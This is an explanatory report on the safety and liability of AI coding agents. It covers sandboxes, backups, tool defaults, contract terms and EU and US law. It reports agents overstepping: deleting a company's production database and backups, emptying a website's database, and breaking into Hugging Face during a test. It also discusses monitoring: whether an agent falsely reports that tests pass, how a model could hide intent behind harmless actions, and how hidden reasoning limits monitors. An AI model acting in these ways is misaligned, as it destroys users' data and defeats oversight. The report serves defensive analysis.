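The safest arrangement for production is to let the agent prepare a change and have a separate deployment system apply it after a person approves. The agent then never holds a production credential. This slows fixes during an outage, when developers most want quick help. Read-only access is a reasonable compromise for investigating problems, though any customer data the agent reads may go to the model supplier.

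These limits take work to set up, and some infrastructure providers don't offer them. A team that can't get a token with suitable permissions may have to keep the agent away from that provider altogether.

### Backups and version control

Backups limit how much data a team can lose. If the team backs up its database every six hours, a deletion destroys at most six hours of new data, and three hours on average. The agent must not have credentials that can delete the backups, so the backups are best kept in a separate account or with another provider. The team also needs to practise restoring them. Otherwise it may learn during an emergency that the copies are incomplete or take a day to load.

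Version control such as Git usually lets a developer restore a file that an agent has ruined, but not work that nobody committed. Claude Code therefore now gives its classifier information about uncommitted work before the agent runs a Git command that might discard it.

Git can't restore a deleted database, because the customers' records were never in the repository. The shop's repository might contain the instructions for creating an `orders` table with columns for the date, product and price, but running them again would produce an empty table. The orders exist only in the database and its backups. Git also can't recall an email, reverse a payment or make a published password secret again.

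### Default settings

Most developers probably keep a tool's default settings, so those settings matter a lot. The table shows four tools' published defaults for agents running on the developer's own computer.

| Tool | Sandbox for commands | Internet access for commands | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Pro, Max and Team, from August 2026) | Optional | Classifier decides | Classifier, then the developer after repeated blocks |
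| Cursor (October 2026) | On where possible | Listed sites | Classifier, sometimes then the developer |
| Codex (April 2026) | On | None | Developer |
| Zed (from version 1.14) | On | None | Developer |

Claude Code relies most on a model's judgement, while Codex and Zed leave the most decisions to the developer. That makes Codex and Zed stricter in theory, but a developer who gets too many prompts may turn the protection off. Cursor combines a sandbox with a classifier, which looks like the best default for ordinary work, although its list of allowed sites is long. On Windows, Cursor and Zed can sandbox commands only through WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs.

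Defaults also change. In May 2026, Cursor stopped offering new users a mode that prompted them about every action. They can still get the same effect with an empty allowlist. In *Run mode not respected*, Paul_Boudreaux complained that an "Enable Auto-review" checkbox had changed the setting for all of the agent's work without proper consent. Cursor replied that the checkbox was an intentional nudge.

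In Cursor, a project can include its own sandbox file, which takes priority over the developer's, so developers should read it before letting an agent work on unfamiliar code. Companies can set a team policy that neither file can weaken.

### What can a tool maker monitor?

Model suppliers often hide a model's reasoning or return only a summary, but the tool maker can still record every tool call and its result. According to Kasper, Copilot, for example, has a debug view that shows developers the prompts, tool calls and results.

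A tool maker can use such records to flag an agent that opens password files unrelated to its task, deletes many files or keeps retrying a blocked action. It can also compare the agent's final message with the log. If the agent reports that all the tests pass, the log should show whether it ran them after its last edit.

Giving these checks the agent's full reasoning might not improve them. Anthropic's classifier was worse at catching overreach when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. However, a model could hide a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can't reliably catch this, and they recommend monitoring the reasoning as well. A tool maker can't fully do that when the model's supplier withholds the reasoning.

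Anthropic, which supplies models to tool makers, says it can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, and it can't see whether a person reviews the work later. A tool maker knows which requests belong together, so it could report suspicious sessions to the supplier, with the details needed to find them.

Monitoring is also useful after a change of model. If the classifier normally blocks 1% of an agent's actions but blocks 3% after the change, the tool maker should find out whether the new model is overstepping more often or the classifier is misclassifying its actions. The tool maker can track these rates without keeping the full text of every session.

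## Who is responsible when a coding agent does harm?

Under most contracts, the customer bears the loss when a coding agent destroys data or writes insecure code. New European rules will give individuals some rights that a contract cannot remove, but the rules do not cover a company's business data. Contracts often place responsibility on someone other than the party best able to prevent the harm.

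### What tool makers promise

A developer normally has a contract with the tool maker but not with the model supplier. For Cursor, the tool maker is Anysphere, which SpaceX now owns. Under both Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* for businesses and its *Terms of Service* for individuals, customers who let the tool run code automatically accept all the risks, including outages, data loss and security holes. The *Terms of Service* also limit what Anysphere can owe an individual to the last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A developer who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 for a destroyed database.

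GitHub requires individual Copilot users to review, test and validate all output before they use it. That requirement is reasonable for code completion, but an agent may run a command before anyone reads it. Cognition AI, which makes the agent Devin and now owns Windsurf, counts the agent's actions as "output" in its *Master Services Agreement* (2026). It accepts no liability if a customer fails to review those actions, and it requires customers to keep their own backups.

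Anysphere guarantees business customers that its service will work substantially as its documentation describes. Jer Crane of PocketOS complained that Cursor's documentation had promised guardrails against destructive actions. A business with this contract could argue that missing guardrails broke the guarantee. Anysphere would probably reply that the customer accepted the risk by turning on automatic execution.

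Anysphere also promises business customers that it will make reasonable efforts to keep malware out of its service, but it gives no guarantee for optional extensions from other companies. Neither clause clearly applies to the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, which carried Anthropic's name although Anthropic had not published it.

Some contracts make it harder for outsiders to learn how well a tool works. Cognition forbids customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information. Anysphere lets its customers share benchmark results only if they include enough detail for others to repeat the tests, which is a much more reasonable condition.

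### What suppliers require of tool makers

Model suppliers protect themselves by limiting their liability to the tool maker and requiring it to pass restrictions on to its users. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a tool maker and its users to follow Anthropic's usage policy. The tool maker must also warn users to check factual claims in the model's answers and must decide where a person should review the output.

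Anthropic's standard terms also forbid customers to resell its services without approval or use them to build a competing product. Read literally, the ban on competing products could apply to any coding agent that competes with Claude Code. Large tool makers probably negotiate their own terms. OpenAI says it typically uses custom contracts with large partners, partly to ensure "safety at scale". The public terms are therefore a better guide to a small tool maker's position than to Cursor's or GitHub's.

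SpaceX's AI company, SpaceXSI, is stricter. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require a tool maker to have enforceable terms with its users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as SpaceXSI's contract does. If someone sues SpaceXSI over a tool built on its models, the tool maker must defend SpaceXSI and pay the resulting costs. The usual limit of 12 months' fees does not apply to that duty, so a start-up could owe far more than it paid for the model.

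| Contract | Who bears the loss of data? | Copyright protection for generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, individuals | The user, if the code ran automatically | None |
| Anysphere, businesses | The customer, if the code ran automatically | Yes, with conditions |
| GitHub, individuals | The user | None, and the user must protect GitHub |
| Anthropic, tool makers | The tool maker | Yes, with exclusions |
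| SpaceXSI, tool makers | The tool maker, except in cases such as gross negligence or fraud | None for tools built on its models |

### Protection against copyright claims

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's costs from a legal claim. Suppose an agent reproduces 50 lines from an open-source project, a company sells software that contains them, and the project's author sues the company. Under an indemnity, the tool maker would pay for the company's defence and any damages, provided the company had met the indemnity's conditions.

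GitHub offers this protection to Copilot Business and Enterprise customers for unmodified suggestions, provided the customer uses a filter that detects matches with public code. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lets customers either set the filter to block matches or view the matches and comply with the licences the filter cites.

These conditions suit code completion better than agents. The filter did not yet apply to Copilot's coding agent when Microsoft described it. Developers also routinely modify the code an agent writes before they release it. A company that relies on the indemnity should ask GitHub in writing whether it covers the agent's work.

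Anysphere's business indemnity is more generous about modified code, excluding it only if the claim relates to the modification. But a customer loses the protection by disabling a safety filter, using code it should have known was likely to infringe, or giving the tool material it had no right to use.

Anthropic's indemnity protects the tool maker, but not the developers who use the tool. It also excludes claims that arise from combining Claude with other companies' technology. The tool maker is probably covered if Claude reproduces protected code by itself, but if the harness fetched that code from elsewhere and Claude copied it, Anthropic could argue that the claim arose from the combination.

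The details of an indemnity can change without much publicity. The indemnity in Cognition AI's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), which applied from January, excluded claims arising from "customer data", defined to include the agent's output. It therefore appeared not to cover the code that customers were most worried about. Cognition replaced those terms in June but kept the broad definition, so the new exclusions are worth checking. At GitHub, the terms depend on the date of purchase, because its *Customer Terms* keep an older Copilot contract for companies that bought licences directly before 5 March 2026.

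Preview features are another common gap in vendors' liability coverage. Anysphere, Cognition and SpaceXSI exclude them from their indemnities or accept no liability for them. GitHub has covered them for enterprise customers since July 2025, without its usual limit on liability, according to its *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025).

All these indemnities concern intellectual property. If an agent writes a login page that lets attackers steal customers' data, the company that published the page has no comparable protection.

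### What changes in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that its maker was careless. A contract cannot exclude this liability, so Anysphere's $100 limit would not apply to such a claim.

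The directive protects people, not companies, and covers lost data only if the owner did not use it for work. If an agent deleted a hobbyist's family photos, the hobbyist might have a claim, but PocketOS would not have had one for its booking records. The hobbyist would still have to convince a court that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, though a warning alone does not make a defective product safe.

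A model built into a tool could count as a component, and the hobbyist could then also claim against the model's supplier. The directive exempts free, open-source software that its authors provide outside any business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product remains liable for defects.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The tampered extension probably qualified as a severe incident, because it put malicious code on users' computers. An agent's mistaken deletion is less likely to qualify, since nobody has attacked the product. Most of the Act's other duties, including rules for secure design, begin on 11 December 2027.

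The AI Act imposes more duties on model suppliers than on tool makers. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Some open-source models are exempt. An ordinary coding assistant is not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so its maker has few duties beyond making clear that users are dealing with AI.

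A tool maker that retrains a model can become its legal supplier. The European Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor could have taken on a supplier's duties if it retrained Kimi K2.5 that heavily to make Composer 2.

### Why American AI laws reach few tool makers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three target large developers of the most capable models. SB 53, for example, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which most tool makers don't do. Its strictest duties apply only to those companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

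These laws also concern much larger harms. SB 53 requires developers to plan for catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. SpaceX may fall under all three because it trains Grok, but that would not give a Grok Build customer a claim for a deleted database.

Such a customer would have to rely mainly on contract law and negligence. In negligence cases, courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the agents, so the case will not show how to divide blame between a model supplier and a tool maker.

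The same argument could apply to a third-party tool. Anysphere lists data loss among the risks of automatic execution, so it could hardly claim that such a loss was unforeseeable. But the warning also helps Anysphere argue that the customer knew the risk. Railway had an even clearer warning from the customer who had already lost a production volume through the same API call. However, many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract, so the contract may determine what the customer can recover.

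### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the PocketOS deletion to the agent's "autonomous decision". An agent cannot pay damages, so this attribution leaves open who should pay them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed one approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which is to put the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. This gives that party a reason to take precautions.

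| What happened | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply? | How? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS lost its production data | Railway | Apply its website's 48-hour delay to the API |
| The older Grok Build uploaded whole projects | SpaceX, as tool maker | Send only what the model needed |
| Server faults made Claude's answers worse in 2025 | Anthropic, as supplier | Test the live service more thoroughly |
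| An agent emptied a personal website's database | The developer | Give the agent a copy to work on |

The case for holding developers responsible is that they choose to use an agent, and only they know which data matters and which credentials the agent could find. But they cannot inspect everything the harness does, and Anthropic's experiment showed that people rarely catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Holding developers responsible for every command they approve would therefore prevent fewer accidents than one might expect.

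A tool maker can protect all its users by making a sandbox the default, and it has better evidence than any single customer about which commands go wrong. Some developers will turn strict defaults off, so it seems fair to hold the tool maker responsible for unsafe defaults and the developer responsible for deliberately removing a protection after a clear warning.

Suppliers can make a model less likely to overstep in every tool that uses it. But they do not control the harness, which strongly affects how often a model oversteps, or the access the developer grants. The case for holding suppliers responsible is strongest when they hide a known weakness or change the model without telling the tool maker, because nobody else can easily discover the problem.

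A delay before permanent deletion protects against mistakes by people and faulty scripts as well as agents, even if infrastructure providers can argue that they only carried out a valid request. If the delay takes a provider's engineers 200 hours to build, and checking every credential takes each of its 10,000 customers one hour, then building the delay takes a fiftieth of the time. Customers would still need to limit their credentials, because a delay would not stop an agent from leaking data.

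This test does not support a contract clause that makes the customer responsible for everything that runs automatically. Such a clause gives the tool maker little financial reason to improve its defaults, although it may still do so to protect its reputation. A fairer contract would make the tool maker pay when a protection it advertised fails, up to a limit it could insure. Unlimited liability could drive small tool makers out of business and leave developers with only the largest companies to choose from.

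All of these arrangements require evidence of what happened, which privacy settings can delete. SpaceXSI warns customers who choose zero data retention that it cannot produce deleted prompts or answers, even for a court. A company that uses this setting should keep its own session logs, with passwords removed, or it may be unable to prove that the tool failed.
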